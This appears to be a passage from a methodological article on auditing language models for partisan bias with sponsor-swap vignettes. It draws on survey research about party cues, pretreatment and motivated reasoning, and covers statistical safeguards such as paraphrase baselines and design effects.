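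Even so, the study's main conclusion held, because respondents were less willing to attack a democracy in every version of the experiment, including the one that best balanced their other beliefs. Failing a placebo test means a rival explanation is possible, but the researcher still has to find out how much of the effect it accounts for.

### Stating the missing details

One remedy is to put the missing facts in the vignette. Dafoe and colleagues call this covariate control, and in one version of their experiment they stated the country's military strength, trade and alliances. This reduced the imbalance in beliefs about trade, alliances and closely related topics such as joint military exercises, but seldom eliminated it. Large differences remained in beliefs about region, wealth, religion, race and oil, which the text did not mention.

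The same thing happened when they repeated a study of support for welfare applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya. Adding a rating of the applicant as a "Poor" or "Excellent" worker reduced the differences in what respondents assumed about her work experience and criminal convictions. Respondents still made different assumptions about whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child.

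Adding more and more details eventually tires respondents and produces combinations that are hard to believe, such as a western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal cases. A detail can even make the imbalance worse. Dafoe and colleagues point out that placing the country in the Middle East makes the word "democracy" a stronger clue to its religion. Similarly, if a vignette about a bill says that public-sector unions support it, a Republican sponsor becomes unusual, and readers may suspect a hidden deal.

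Naming a real case can also fix many details at once. In a separate experiment, identifying the country as Iran reduced the differences in background beliefs but did not eliminate them. Naming a real senator would similarly bring in a known voting record, as well as what respondents already know about who supports the policy (pretreatment).

### Making the sponsor a matter of chance

Dafoe and colleagues devised a second remedy, the embedded natural experiment, in which the difference between the texts results from an accident described in the scenario. In their example, a disgruntled officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. In one text the president dies and the army sets up a dictatorship. In the other the bullet hits the president's shoulder and democracy survives. Because the outcome depends on a small difference in the bullet's path, respondents have little reason to change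 their guesses about the country's religion or oil.

This version reduced the imbalance far more than the others, even on trade and alliances, which the covariate-control version had stated outright. But its result applies most directly to countries where one death could end democracy, and respondents thought the scenario much more typical of the Middle East and North Africa than of western Europe. The shooting might also have made them sympathize with the surviving president. To check this, the researchers wrote a version in which the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy, and the estimated effect of democracy was similar.

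Even a lottery can leave some imbalance in what respondents assume. Dafoe and colleagues worked with Audrey Latura on an experiment testing whether subsidized childcare makes people more willing to accept a demanding promotion. All respondents read that their firm allocated free childcare places by lottery, but those who won still pictured the firm somewhat differently from those who lost. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that, because the text did not give the odds, winners may have assumed there were many places and losers that there were few.

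A sponsor-swap test could borrow the idea by having a nonpartisan office draft the bill and a fair coin decide which of two willing senators, one from each party, introduces it. The senator's party would then give no information about who wrote the bill, and the stated odds would avoid the problem with the childcare lottery. But the scenario also shows that the bill has a supporter in each party, and the sponsor only introduces a bill that someone else wrote. An evaluator that treats both senators alike in this test might still mark down a bill that a Republican had written.

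### The controlled direct effect

When an auditor states the funding and reruns the test, the remaining gap is a controlled direct effect. This is the effect of changing the sponsor while holding a possible intermediate fact at a chosen value. Writing m for the stated funding,

CDE(m) = Y(p, A, m) − Y(p, B, m).

The original gap minus the controlled direct effect is the amount that stating the fact eliminated. In the childcare example, the controlled direct effect is zero with or without a tax rise, so stating how the policy is funded eliminates the whole gap.

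A second evaluator makes the same guesses about funding but is harder on a tax rise when it comes from A:

| Text of the bill | Sponsor A | Sponsor B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding not stated | 2.9 | 4.4 | −1.5 |
| Tax rise stated | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| No tax rise stated | 5 | 5 | 0 |

When the vignette states that taxes will rise, the evaluator penalizes A more heavily for the same tax. An auditor who tested only the sentence ruling out a tax rise would miss this, because the gap closes in that case, and might conclude that the evaluator had only been guessing about funding. An auditor should therefore test each plausible value of a fact.

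Even the full table is not enough to determine how much of the 1.5-point gap came from the evaluator's guess about funding. Stating the fact eliminates 1.5 points in one case and 0.5 in the other, but each figure combines two effects, because the sponsor changes both the guess and how much a tax rise matters. The chance of a tax rise differs by 40 percentage points between the sponsors, and a tax rise lowers A's rating by three points and B's by two. The guess therefore accounts for 1.2 points of the gap if the auditor uses A's ratings and 0.8 if the auditor uses B's.

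Both figures also assume the evaluator reported its probabilities accurately. Because the auditor measured those probabilities rather than setting them, another factor might have influenced both the probabilities and the verdict. Splitting the gap into parts requires a further assumption, such as that the sponsor never changes how much a tax rise affects the verdict.

The added sentence can also break information equivalence. Dafoe and colleagues note that estimating a controlled direct effect requires a similar assumption, that the new information changes only the belief it is meant to fix. A promise of no new taxes might lead the evaluator to predict cuts to schools, and deeper cuts from one party than from the other.

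### Motivated reasoning or different beliefs

Psychologists often use party cues to look for politically motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion that suits their side. But a cue can change beliefs as well as motivation, as it did in Cohen's fourth welfare study. Tappin and colleagues call this a violation of excludability. They raise the same objection to a related design, outcome switching, in which the same research methods appear to produce either a politically welcome result or an unwelcome one.

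Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, explain why the results are so hard to interpret. They start from Bayesian updating, which in its simplest form amounts to

new belief = old belief + w × (message − old belief).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when people trust the message and smaller when they are confident in what they already believed.

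Suppose two voters both expect a programme to cost $100 million and then read an official estimate of $200 million. One gives the estimate a weight of 0.8 and now expects $180 million. The other gives it a weight of 0.1 and expects $110 million. The second voter may have discounted the estimate because it was unwelcome, which would be motivated reasoning. But a voter who wanted only to be accurate, and who had long distrusted the office behind the estimate, would arrive at the same $110 million. Druckman and McGrath call this the observational equivalence problem. It is especially severe in politics because people tend to trust sources that share their views.

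Moving away from a message's position can reflect either motivated resistance or sensible inference. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment in which Republicans each saw one of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change. None of the messages raised support, and three lowered it. Motivated resistance could explain the drop, but a listener who believes that a speaker is well informed and has opposing interests can also sensibly do the reverse of what the speaker recommends. Cohen's liberals could have moved away from Republican-backed plans for the same reason.

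Researchers can measure prior beliefs and control for them. If an effect of political identity then disappears, it is not positive evidence of motivated reasoning, according to *Reasoning about climate change*, because people seeking accuracy could also have produced it. The controls can't rule out motivated reasoning either, because political identity may have shaped the prior beliefs. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) concludes that earlier research as a whole does not justify claims that partisan motivated reasoning is pervasive or inevitable. Druckman and McGrath note that motivated reasoning may still be common, since their point is that it is hard to detect.

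Auditors of language models can avoid part of this dispute. If a party's name changes a verdict that it should not affect, they can object without showing that partisan preference caused the change. They still have to determine which verdicts the name should not affect.

### When party should not matter

Some judgments should not depend on the sponsor's party. If a statute lets a governor suspend an agency's rules for 90 days and the governor suspends them for 120, the suspension exceeds the statute regardless of the sponsor's party. If an evaluator calls it lawful under a Democratic sponsor and unlawful under a Republican one, what Republicans usually do cannot justify the difference. The objection that a party name supports inferences about the policy is therefore much weaker for this kind of question.

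The vignette has to contain the relevant facts and law. If the statute requires an emergency and the text doesn't say whether there was one, the evaluator may guess, and the party named may affect that guess. Courts sometimes consider a law's purpose. A sponsor's recorded statements may then be relevant evidence, but a party label alone is very weak evidence.

Political syllogisms make cleaner material for a sponsor-swap test because whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on any missing fact about the world.

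Other questions are at the opposite extreme, where ignoring the party would be a mistake. Someone forecasting whether a bill will pass should want to know if its sponsor belongs to the majority. *Political expertise ecological rationality and party cues* judges how well people use such cues by the standard of ecological rationality, under which a cue is worth using if it helps predict the thing in question. The study found that even state legislators became less accurate when the profiles they were judging included more cues of low predictive value.

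| Question | Is the sponsor's party relevant? |
|---|---|
| Will the bill pass? | Yes, together with who controls the legislature |
| Is the sponsor sincere about cutting spending? | Yes, as weak evidence beside the sponsor's own record |
| Will the programme lead to a tax rise? | Yes if the text leaves funding open, and much less if it settles the matter |
| Should the legislature adopt the bill? | Only through facts that the text leaves out |
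| Does the bill allow a suspension longer than 90 days? | No |
| Was the suspension lawful, given these facts and this statute? | No, unless the law makes the sponsor's purpose relevant |
| Does this conclusion follow from these premises? | No |

The question in most sponsor-swap tests is whether the evaluator supports a policy, which falls in the middle of the table. This question resembles what voters decide, but its results are the hardest to interpret. An auditor can add a legal or logical question about the same bill. If the sponsor's name changes that answer too, inference about missing facts becomes a much less convincing explanation for the other changes.

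### Missing facts in language models

Language models, like people, have this problem. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, play a grocery shopper and varied the prices of 40 products from zero to twice the usual level. They also asked the model to fill in facts the prompt left out. When the current price was higher, the model gave higher prices for the shopper's previous purchase and for a competing product, and a longer time until the product expired.

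Today's price cannot change what a shopper paid last time, but the two prices are usually correlated in real shops, and models learn from real-world data. The simulated purchases were also implausible. As prices rose, willingness to buy fell in a survey of 1,000 Americans, but in the model's simulation it first rose and then fell.

Stating the missing facts helped only up to a point. Describing the shopper's demographics brought the model's answers closer to the human ones. But when Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing product in a test with Coca-Cola, the simulated shoppers bought Coke if it cost no more than the competitor and refused it otherwise, though real shoppers are less attentive. In another test, as the description of each shopper expanded from 14 characteristics to 30, the error fell and then rose. Likewise, a model that reads a sentence about taxes in a childcare bill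 may give taxes more weight than it otherwise would.

Gui and Toubia had more success when they told the model that the price had been drawn at random. This reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60% across several OpenAI models. They argue that the original prompt was ambiguous because it could be read as a question about what happens when someone sets a price, or about what tends to be true when a product has that price. Their revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers' behaviour, which may account for some of the improvement. In a sponsor-swap test, telling the model that the sponsor had been chosen at random would also reveal that it was in an experiment.

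### A procedure for auditing models

These methods can be combined into a procedure for language models:

1. Run the vignette under each sponsor with the missing facts left out, and record the gap.
2. In fresh sessions, ask the model how likely various unstated facts are under each sponsor.
3. Choose the facts that differ and could affect the verdict. Add them to the vignette in the same words for every sponsor, with a separate version for each plausible value.
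4. Ask the model about those facts again, to check that it accepts what the text now says.
5. Rerun the original question and compare the new gaps with the old one.

The questions in the second step should cover both the policy and its setting. A sponsor can influence how a bill is funded, but cannot change which state the bill comes from or who was already governor. If the word "Republican" makes the model more likely to place the governor bill in Texas or assume that the governor is a Republican, the model may be judging a different situation.

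Differences in these answers do not prove that the guesses caused the gap. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes this point about audits that vary people's names, where a model may associate a surname with an elite university without favouring that surname in a later decision. The reruns test whether the guess matters to the verdict. An auditor should also name the sponsor in more than one way because, as *Compared to What?* (2026) argues, a prompt edit may not correspond to one well-defined intervention.

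The fourth step matters because a model may treat a stated fact as less likely to be true when it comes from one party than from the other. Suppose the childcare bill now rules out a tax rise, but the evaluator still assigns one a 20% probability under sponsor A and 5% under B. With its original ratings of 3 with a tax rise and 5 without, it would score the bill 4.6 under A and 4.9 under B. The remaining gap of 0.3 looks like party preference but comes entirely from the difference in those probabilities. Whether that difference is fair depends on how often each party has kept promises not to raise taxes.

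If the gap closes once the facts are fixed and the model accepts them, inference better explains the original difference. If a gap remains, the case for party preference is stronger, but the model may be inferring something the auditor did not ask about. The auditor can then look for other missing facts or switch to a question that the text answers completely.

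## Choosing policies and sponsors for the vignettes

A policy can suggest its sponsor's party even when no sponsor is named. Many Americans who read an unattributed proposal to raise the minimum wage would guess that it came from a Democrat, and a language model might well guess the same. The blind condition then works much as if the text contained a party cue. Such prior knowledge, or pretreatment, limits which policies and sponsors an auditor can usefully put in a vignette.

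### Two Danish experiments on pretreatment

*Assessing the Influence of Political Parties on Public Opinion* (Slothuus, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of pretreatment. In exposure-based pretreatment, people have already heard where a party stands on the policy, usually from the news, and have adjusted their opinions. In reputation-based pretreatment, they have never heard of the proposal but can work out the party's position from what it usually stands for. In both cases, an experiment measures only the added effect of telling people the party's position.

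The first experiment tested the effect of a party's reputation. In spring 2006, interviewers asked 1,919 Danish adults by telephone whether Denmark should spend more to reduce CO2 emissions. They attributed the idea to "some people", the Social Democrats (centre-left), the Red-Green Alliance (left-wing) or the Conservatives (centre-right). All three parties held this position, but voters would not have expected it from the Conservatives. In an election survey the year before, Danes had rated how green each party's policies were on a scale from 0 to 1. The Red-Green Alliance averaged 0.86, the Social Democrats 0.65 and the Conservatives 0.40.

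The second experiment tested exposure. In May 2010 the Social Democrats and an allied party proposed that Danes work one more hour a week to improve public finances. The idea didn't fit the reputation of parties with close ties to the unions, but it dominated political news for weeks. The centre-right parties attacked the economic plan that contained it, although they too wanted people to work more. In June, Slothuus surveyed 1,803 people online and attributed the proposal to either "some people", the Social Democrats or the centre-right Liberals.

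The table shows how far each party's name moved support, as a share of the full scale, compared with "some people".

| Policy and sponsor | Did voters expect it? | Centre-left voters | Centre-right voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 spending, Social Democrats | Yes | No significant change | No significant change |
| CO2 spending, Red-Green Alliance | Yes | No significant change | No significant change |
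| CO2 spending, Conservatives | No | No significant change | +15% |
| Longer hours, Social Democrats | Yes | No significant change | No significant change |
| Longer hours, Liberals | No | −5% | +9% |

Only the unexpected sponsors moved opinion. For centre-right voters, every unexpected sponsor was also from their own side, so we can't tell whether surprise or loyalty moved them. Centre-left voters make a better test, because the Social Democrats were on their side and had no effect. In the first experiment, these voters averaged 0.82 out of 1 when no party was named, which left little room for an increase. In the second, they averaged 0.68, and naming the Social Democrats still didn't raise it. That is the clearest sign that they had already taken their party's position into account.

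Slothuus also asked the people who had seen no party name which party had proposed the longer hours. Among voters for the main parties of the two blocs, 93% named a centre-left party. Less politically aware centre-right voters, who were somewhat less likely to know this, lowered their support by 17% of the scale when they read that the Social Democrats had proposed the longer hours. More aware centre-right voters did not change their support, apparently because they had already assumed this.

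Pretreatment might explain some other weak results. Slothuus points to a Canadian study in which naming the New Democratic Party, the least known party, moved opinion more than naming the well-known Liberals. But it can't explain everything. Cohen found large effects on welfare, where the parties' reputations were long established, and Bullock's party cues had about the same effect before and after an intense national debate on health care.

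### How pretreatment distorts the blind condition

Suppose an evaluator reading the blind version assumes sponsor A with probability a and sponsor B with probability b. Otherwise it thinks of no sponsor and gives the rating N. If it averages over these possibilities, the blind verdict is

Y(p, 0) = a × Y(p, A) + b × Y(p, B) + (1 − a − b) × N.

An evaluator might rate a minimum-wage bill 4 without assuming a sponsor, 5 under a Democrat and 3 under a Republican. If it treats an unsigned bill as 90% likely to come from a Democrat and 10% likely to come from a Republican, it would rate the blind version 4.8. The auditor would then find that the Democrat's name adds 0.2 points and the Republican's name removes 1.8, and would wrongly conclude that the evaluator mainly penalises Republicans, when each name actually moves the rating one point from 4.

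Comparing the two named versions directly still gives the correct gap of two points. Slothuus's results show the same pattern. The parties seem to have no influence when an expected sponsor is compared with "some people", but a clear influence when the Conservatives are compared with the Social Democrats. When a policy reveals its sponsor, an auditor can still report the gap between the names, but not how much of it each name caused.

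Even the direct comparison requires the evaluator to believe both labels. Someone who knows that a Democrat wrote a bill may not accept a vignette that credits it to a Republican.

### Finding sponsors that are both plausible and true

Sevenans and van Erkel (2025), in *How Out-Party Cues Cause Citizens to Shift Their Policy Preferences*, argue that experimenters can assign positions to parties at random only on issues that are not very ideological or not salient, because the cues would not be credible on other issues. Their own experiment, in the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, used only positions that parties had actually taken. Respondents had rated the same proposals five months earlier, so the researchers could measure changes of opinion without swapping parties.

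When people learned that a party they disliked supported a proposal, they became more likely to assume, sometimes wrongly, that their own party opposed it. This assumption explained part of their change of opinion, and dislike of the other party seemed to explain the rest. A vignette that names one party can therefore lead to assumptions about a party it doesn't mention. An auditor can prevent this by stating both parties' positions.

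In *Does party trump ideology*, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found another way to keep cues truthful. During his presidential campaign, Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on abortion, immigration, guns, health care, climate change and the minimum wage, so they could credit him with either position without inventing anything.

BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?* describes how the two researchers, who both work at the university, randomly divided a representative sample of 1,300 Americans into three groups. One group read that Trump had said he supported liberal policies, such as a minimum wage above $10, and then answered whether they supported them too. Another group read about his conservative statements before answering, and the control group answered without any mention of Trump.

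Many respondents moved toward whichever position they were told Trump held. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to do so. Conservatives became more willing to support a liberal policy when they heard that Trump supported it. Pretreatment would predict the strong response among people with little political knowledge, since they were the least likely to have heard his positions before. The response also fits a simpler explanation, that people who know less about a policy rely more on a politician they trust. A later study with a similar design, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, found that when Trump's position matched the usual party line, people followed it more readily on issues they considered important.

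This design keeps the politician and reverses his position, so it can show whether Republicans follow Trump away from conservative policy, but not whether they would judge a bill differently if a Democrat sponsored it. The Danish proposal on working hours is a closer model for a sponsor-swap test, because parties on both sides actually supported it. An auditor could look for American bills with sponsors from both parties and name one sponsor at a time. Each version would be true, though incomplete. But such bills are probably less divisive than most, so the test may understate how much names affect verdicts on contested policies.

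### Party cues in real news

Vignettes also make the sponsor more prominent than ordinary political text does. A typical vignette names the party in its first few words and then describes the policy in a sentence. In *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte (2025) took 70 real articles about political proposals and prepared two versions of each, with and without the party cues. In survey experiments with 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinion. Skytte notes that real news often contains more policy information than artificial vignettes do, and that its party cues are subtler and more ambiguous.

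The extra policy information probably explains part of the difference, since Tappin and McKay found experimentally that such information weakens party cues. But pretreatment could also make the effects look small, because readers of a real article about a familiar dispute may know which party is behind a proposal even after an editor has removed every mention of the party. Parties could therefore have a considerable influence on opinion before anyone reads the article, even if the effects in real news are modest.

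Averages over many articles can also hide a lot of variation. Osmundsen's *Do Party Cues Matter in Real-World News?* describes a similar design with 80 Associated Press articles. It also lists features that changed the size of the effect in earlier experiments, such as policy information, cues from interest groups, the difficulty of the issue and how polarised politicians are over it.

Skytte's results come from people, so they can't show whether a model would also react less to a sponsor's name in a long document than in a one-sentence vignette. An auditor can find out by testing the same bills at both lengths, with the name where it would normally appear. If the gap between sponsors shrinks in the full text, the short vignette poorly predicts how the model will treat a bill that a legislative aide pastes in whole.

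### What models know about parties

Models learn from text that includes real bills, news about them and the names of their sponsors, so they can have both kinds of pretreatment. A model may recall a particular bill, or it may recognise the kind of bill one party usually proposes. In this respect it probably resembles Slothuus's best-informed respondents more than the average voter.

Using a bill introduced after the model's training data ends prevents recall, as long as the model can't search the web. This only works temporarily, because later models will train on later text, which may include the auditor's own published vignettes. Even a model that hasn't seen the bill can use reputation to guess who proposed a new tax cut.

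Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, tested seven models on how much eight parties in Japan and South Korea emphasize different issues. The correct answers came from the Manifesto Project, whose trained coders record how much of each party's manifesto deals with each issue. For some questions, the models had to pick which of a country's four parties emphasized an issue most and which emphasized it least. For others, they had to rate a single party's emphasis on a four-level scale from "not really addressed" to "a core priority".

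| Task | Models correct | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Place one party on the scale | 22.4% | 37.9% |

The last column gives the score for always choosing the most common correct answer. Models did much better than this when comparing parties and worse when placing one party on the scale. Their placements were too high. They called an issue a moderate or core priority in 72.2% of answers, when it was one in only 33.7% of cases. When the prompt supplied the correct levels, accuracy rose to 95.6%, so the models could use the scale once they had the facts. Attia and Chudziak suggest that ordinary text often compares parties but rarely measures them.

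The study concerns how much parties write about an issue, not which side they take. American parties may also be easier for models because English training text covers them at length. Still, the results are a reason to ask a model which party is more likely to have proposed a bill, and to be wary of asking how left-wing the bill is on a scale from 0 to 10.

### Asking the model to guess the sponsor

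An auditor can check the blind condition by showing it to the model in a fresh session and adding a question such as:

> Which party is the sponsor of this bill more likely to belong to: Democratic, Republican, or is it impossible to tell?

This adapts the question Slothuus asked people who had seen no party's name. If the model confidently guesses a party, the blind condition is not blind, even if the guess is wrong, because the model may judge the bill as that party's work. The Danes who named the centre-left overlooked that centre-right parties also wanted longer hours, but their opinions still depended on what they believed.

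Offering the parties as options will reveal knowledge that an open question would miss, because a model that can't produce a fact may still pick it from a list. Attia and Chudziak describe research by Calderon and colleagues in which leading models had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but failed to recall 25–33% of them without extra computation at the time of answering. The auditor should also shuffle the order of the parties, in case the model tends to choose the first.

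Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. In the placement task, Claude Sonnet gave a "don't know" answer in 54.2% of cases and Mistral Large in 1.4%. A model that often declines may choose "impossible to tell" and still lean strongly towards one party, so it is worth running the question again without that option.

The model should put its answer on a separate last line in a fixed format. When Attia and Chudziak instead extracted answers from free prose, measured agreement between a model's own answers about which party had the most emphasis fell from 86.2% to 58.0%, largely because of extraction errors.

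Confidence is harder to measure. Repeating the question is not enough, because a model with little randomness in its output may answer "Democratic" a hundred times when it only slightly prefers that answer. The auditor can instead ask for a percentage, then ask the same question about bills with known sponsors to check how often guesses made with "90%" confidence are right. For the minimum-wage bill above, a 60–40 guess would move the blind verdict 0.2 points from its true value of 4, while a 90–10 guess would move it 0.8 points. Whether a 0.2-point shift is acceptable depends on the smallest effect the auditor wants to detect.

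A model might also guess the sponsor when asked but ignore that guess when rating the bill. Comparing many policies can help show whether the guess affects the ratings. If it does, blind ratings should be closer to those under the expected sponsor than to those under the unexpected one. However, an unexpected sponsor can have an effect of its own. In the Danish CO2 experiment, politically aware centre-left voters already favoured the spending, but their support rose by 10% of the scale when they heard that the Conservatives wanted it too. Slothuus suggests that they may have seen this as a sign of consensus or a sign that the problem was urgent.

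Policies that fail the check are still useful, because discarding them would leave mostly technical measures like the governor bill, on which party cues may be unusually strong. A better set contains similar numbers of policies that the model attributes to Democrats, to Republicans and to neither. The auditor can then report the signed gap for each group, and use the blind condition to divide the gap only for policies the model attributes to neither party.

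### Real, altered and invented material

In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues doubt that adding context to an experiment always reduces control and makes the results harder to generalise, as is usually thought. An earlier version of the paper separates three choices that are often confused: whether the situation is hypothetical, whether the actors are real, and how much detail the text gives. A vignette can combine a real bill with an invented senator, or an invented bill with a real senator, and each combination has its own problems.

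| Choice | Realism | Prior knowledge | Information equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party label, such as "a Republican senator" | Moderate, since real bills have named sponsors | Party reputation | Evaluators may imagine different kinds of senator |
| Named politician | High | Party reputation and personal record | Weakest, because two politicians differ in far more than party |
| Invented politician | Fairly high, unless the evaluator notices that the person doesn't exist | Party reputation | Better, if only the party changes |
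| Real bill | High | Possible recall of the bill, its sponsor and its fate | Weak if the evaluator knows that one label is false |
| Altered bill | Fairly high | Less recall, but reputation remains | Better, if the alterations hide the source |
| Invented bill | Depends on the writer | No recall, but reputation remains | Best, since the writer can state the missing facts |

Real politicians suit questions about those politicians. Replacing Nancy Pelosi with Mitch McConnell, as Hertz did in effect by giving each of them a range of positions, changes the sponsor's state, gender, chamber and reputation as well as party, and any of these could change the verdict. An invented legislator avoids most of this problem if only the party changes and the name stays the same, as in Bullock's articles. A different name could also suggest a different gender or ethnicity.

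When a vignette uses a real bill, a model may recognise the text and reply that the bill had a different sponsor, which survey respondents rarely do. The auditor should count such corrections separately, since they are not verdicts on the policy. A model can also recognise the bill without mentioning it, so the auditor should ask it directly whether it recognises the text and can give the bill's number or author.

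The auditor can make a bill harder to recognise by changing details such as its state, its title or a time limit (from 90 days to 75, for example), then repeat both the recognition question and the guess about the party. If the model no longer recognises the bill but still confidently names the same party, it still associates the policy with that party, and only a change to the policy itself could remove that association. Altered figures can also change a bill's merits, so every sponsor's version needs the same alterations.

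Invented bills give the auditor the most control, but they can reflect the writer's assumptions about what each party wants. They may also look artificial enough that a model treats the prompt as a possible test.

An altered bill with one invented legislator whose party changes is probably most useful for measuring a preference between parties. A recent real bill, used in full, is better for predicting what a legislative aide will see, though the result will be harder to interpret. An auditor who can run both tests should use the same policies in each, since the difference between the two gaps would show how much the choice of material matters for that model.

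## Separating a sponsor effect from sensitivity to wording

When each person in a survey experiment reads only one version of a bill, the results can show that the sponsor's name changes the average verdict, but not how many people would answer differently under the other sponsor's name. For example, 62% of those who read the Democratic version might approve of the bill, compared with 54% of those who read the Republican version. If every change favoured the Democrat, only 8% of people would answer differently under the other name. But if 46% would approve only under the Democrat and 38% only under the Republican, 84% would answer differently. The survey results would be the same in both cases.

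A model can judge both versions in separate conversations, so an auditor can compare the two verdicts on each bill and count how many changed. This is the largest difference between the study designs used for humans and for models.

The count still includes sampling noise. If a model approves a bill with probability q whoever sponsors it, two single runs will disagree with probability

2q(1 − q).

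That is 18% when q is 0.9 and 50% when q is 0.5. Running each version 20 times and taking the majority verdict removes most of this noise, except on bills where the model is close to evenly split. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns of the opposite error. Some research software caches a model's reply and returns it whenever the same prompt is repeated, which makes the model look perfectly stable, so the auditor has to turn caching off.

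### One model is one respondent

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains why it is a mistake to treat 10,000 verdicts from one model like 10,000 survey responses. Fresh conversations may be independent draws from the model's range of possible answers, but they share the same parameters and training, so they are not independent in the way that different people are. Lin calls the mistake pseudoreplication and compares it to having one participant read 40 sentences and then counting 40 participants.

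The design effect measures how much information the repetition adds. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula,

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of answers per item and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same item. Suppose a model judges 200 bills 50 times each under one sponsor, and ρ is 0.9. The design effect is 45.1, so the 10,000 answers contain about as much information on the model's overall approval rate as 222 independent ones. An auditor who ignored this would report a standard error 6.7 times too small.

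A simple remedy is to average the runs for each version of a bill, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the uncertainty from the resulting 200 differences, one per bill. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies this by treating test questions as a sample from a larger population. For a sponsor-swap test, that population might be all the bills introduced in state legislatures in a year. The interval around the result describes how this model would treat other bills of that kind, provided the 200 resemble them. If the set includes ten variants of the governor bill, they belong in one cluster, since their differences will probably be correlated.

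*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) follows this rule. The study made 1.35 million calls to ten models but bases its intervals on at most 18 moral dilemmas. Huang explains that the calls make the cell estimates stable but do not add degrees of freedom.

None of this supports a claim about language models in general, because the sample size for such a claim is the number of models tested. Lin advises treating comparisons of fewer than about five models as descriptions of those models only. *GYROval* reports that even with 11 to 20 models, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% can have an actual rate of 8–12%.

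### Every swap is also a rewording

An auditor who wants to change a single variable, such as a sponsor's party, must do it by changing text. In *Compared to What?*, Zihao Yang and colleagues argue that every such edit is a compound treatment, because it changes both the variable and the words that convey it, and a model may react to any change of words. There is little reason to expect prompts to satisfy treatment variation irrelevance, the assumption in causal inference that all ways of delivering a treatment have the same effect.

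Their first example uses 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and leaves out cases where gender matters clinically. When they swapped the patient's gender, a model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer 14.9% of the time. They then had GPT-5.2 reword one sentence of each question without changing the gender. The answers changed 14.1% of the time, which is not significantly different (p = 0.27). Without this comparison, a reader could take the 14.9% to mean that about one diagnosis in seven depends on the patient's gender.

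A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, gave a different result. Gender swaps changed 7.4% of its answers and paraphrases changed 6.0%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Subtracting the paraphrase baseline reduced the apparent effect of gender from 7.4 percentage points to 1.4 but did not eliminate it.

The paraphrase has to alter about as much text as the swap does. Yang and colleagues measured the amount of changed text in tokens, the words and word fragments a model processes. As the share of tokens changed by a harmless rewording rose from 5% to 60%, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. An auditor who compared a one-word party swap with a wholesale rewrite would therefore underestimate the party's effect, and one who compared a long biography of the sponsor with a one-word paraphrase would overestimate it.

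To match the amount of text changed, GPT-5.2 tried up to 50 times to come within half a percentage point of the target. One gender swap changed one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". In the governor vignette, replacing "Democratic" with "Republican" changes one word, so a suitable paraphrase might replace "introduced" with "proposed".

Yang and colleagues applied the method to MedPerturb, an earlier study of whether irrelevant details affect medical advice. MedPerturb asks three yes/no questions about each of 100 patients, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. It uses four kinds of edit: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. Combining the questions and edits with two Llama models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. Only five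 showed a significantly larger change than the matched paraphrase, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller model.

The measured effect of colourful language depended heavily on the baseline. Yang and colleagues also added one irrelevant sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment", to every case. When judging whether patients could manage at home, the smaller model changed its answer 26 percentage points more often with colourful language than with this sentence, and the larger model 10 points more often. Compared with a matched paraphrase, the gap was 17 points for the smaller model and 2 for the larger.

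### Why removing randomness is not enough

Some auditors try to avoid the problem by making the model's output deterministic, so that the same prompt always produces the same answer. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) used this setting when adding phrases about insurance, housing and similar matters to patients' records, so that any change could be attributed to the added phrase. The setting rules out sampling noise but not sensitivity to wording, because a deterministic model can still change its answer in response to an irrelevant phrase.

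Reversing the order of two items can change the answer much more often than repeating the same request does. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political science replications, repeated 493 requests to choose between two items and got the same winner in 98.6% of cases. Listing the two items in the opposite order changed the winner in 8.8% of cases in one study and 8.5% in another.

Yang and colleagues tested this on MedPerturb by drawing ten answers to each prompt. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed changes larger than the model's randomness could explain. Twelve of those 14 were not significant when compared with paraphrases, including both cases in which a gender swap had looked significant. The two comparisons use different statistics, so the stricter baseline may not explain all twelve of these results. Still, a sponsor-swap test that checks only for random variation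 will probably detect many effects that any rewording could produce.

### Whether the method can detect a real effect

A method that rejects 115 of 120 effects might be too strict. To check this, Yang and colleagues again swapped the patients' gender but asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger, far above the paraphrase baseline. To check whether the method was too lenient, they kept this question and made each patient a year older, which should not affect the answer. On the smaller model, only one of the five measures crossed the significance threshold, and it did so narrowly.

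A sponsor-swap test can include similar checks. When the model is asked which party the sponsor belongs to, its answer should flip in nearly 100% of swaps. Changing the senator's age from 51 to 52 should affect verdicts about as much as a paraphrase does. If the first check fails, the model is not using the label, and a small gap in its verdicts is little evidence of consistency.

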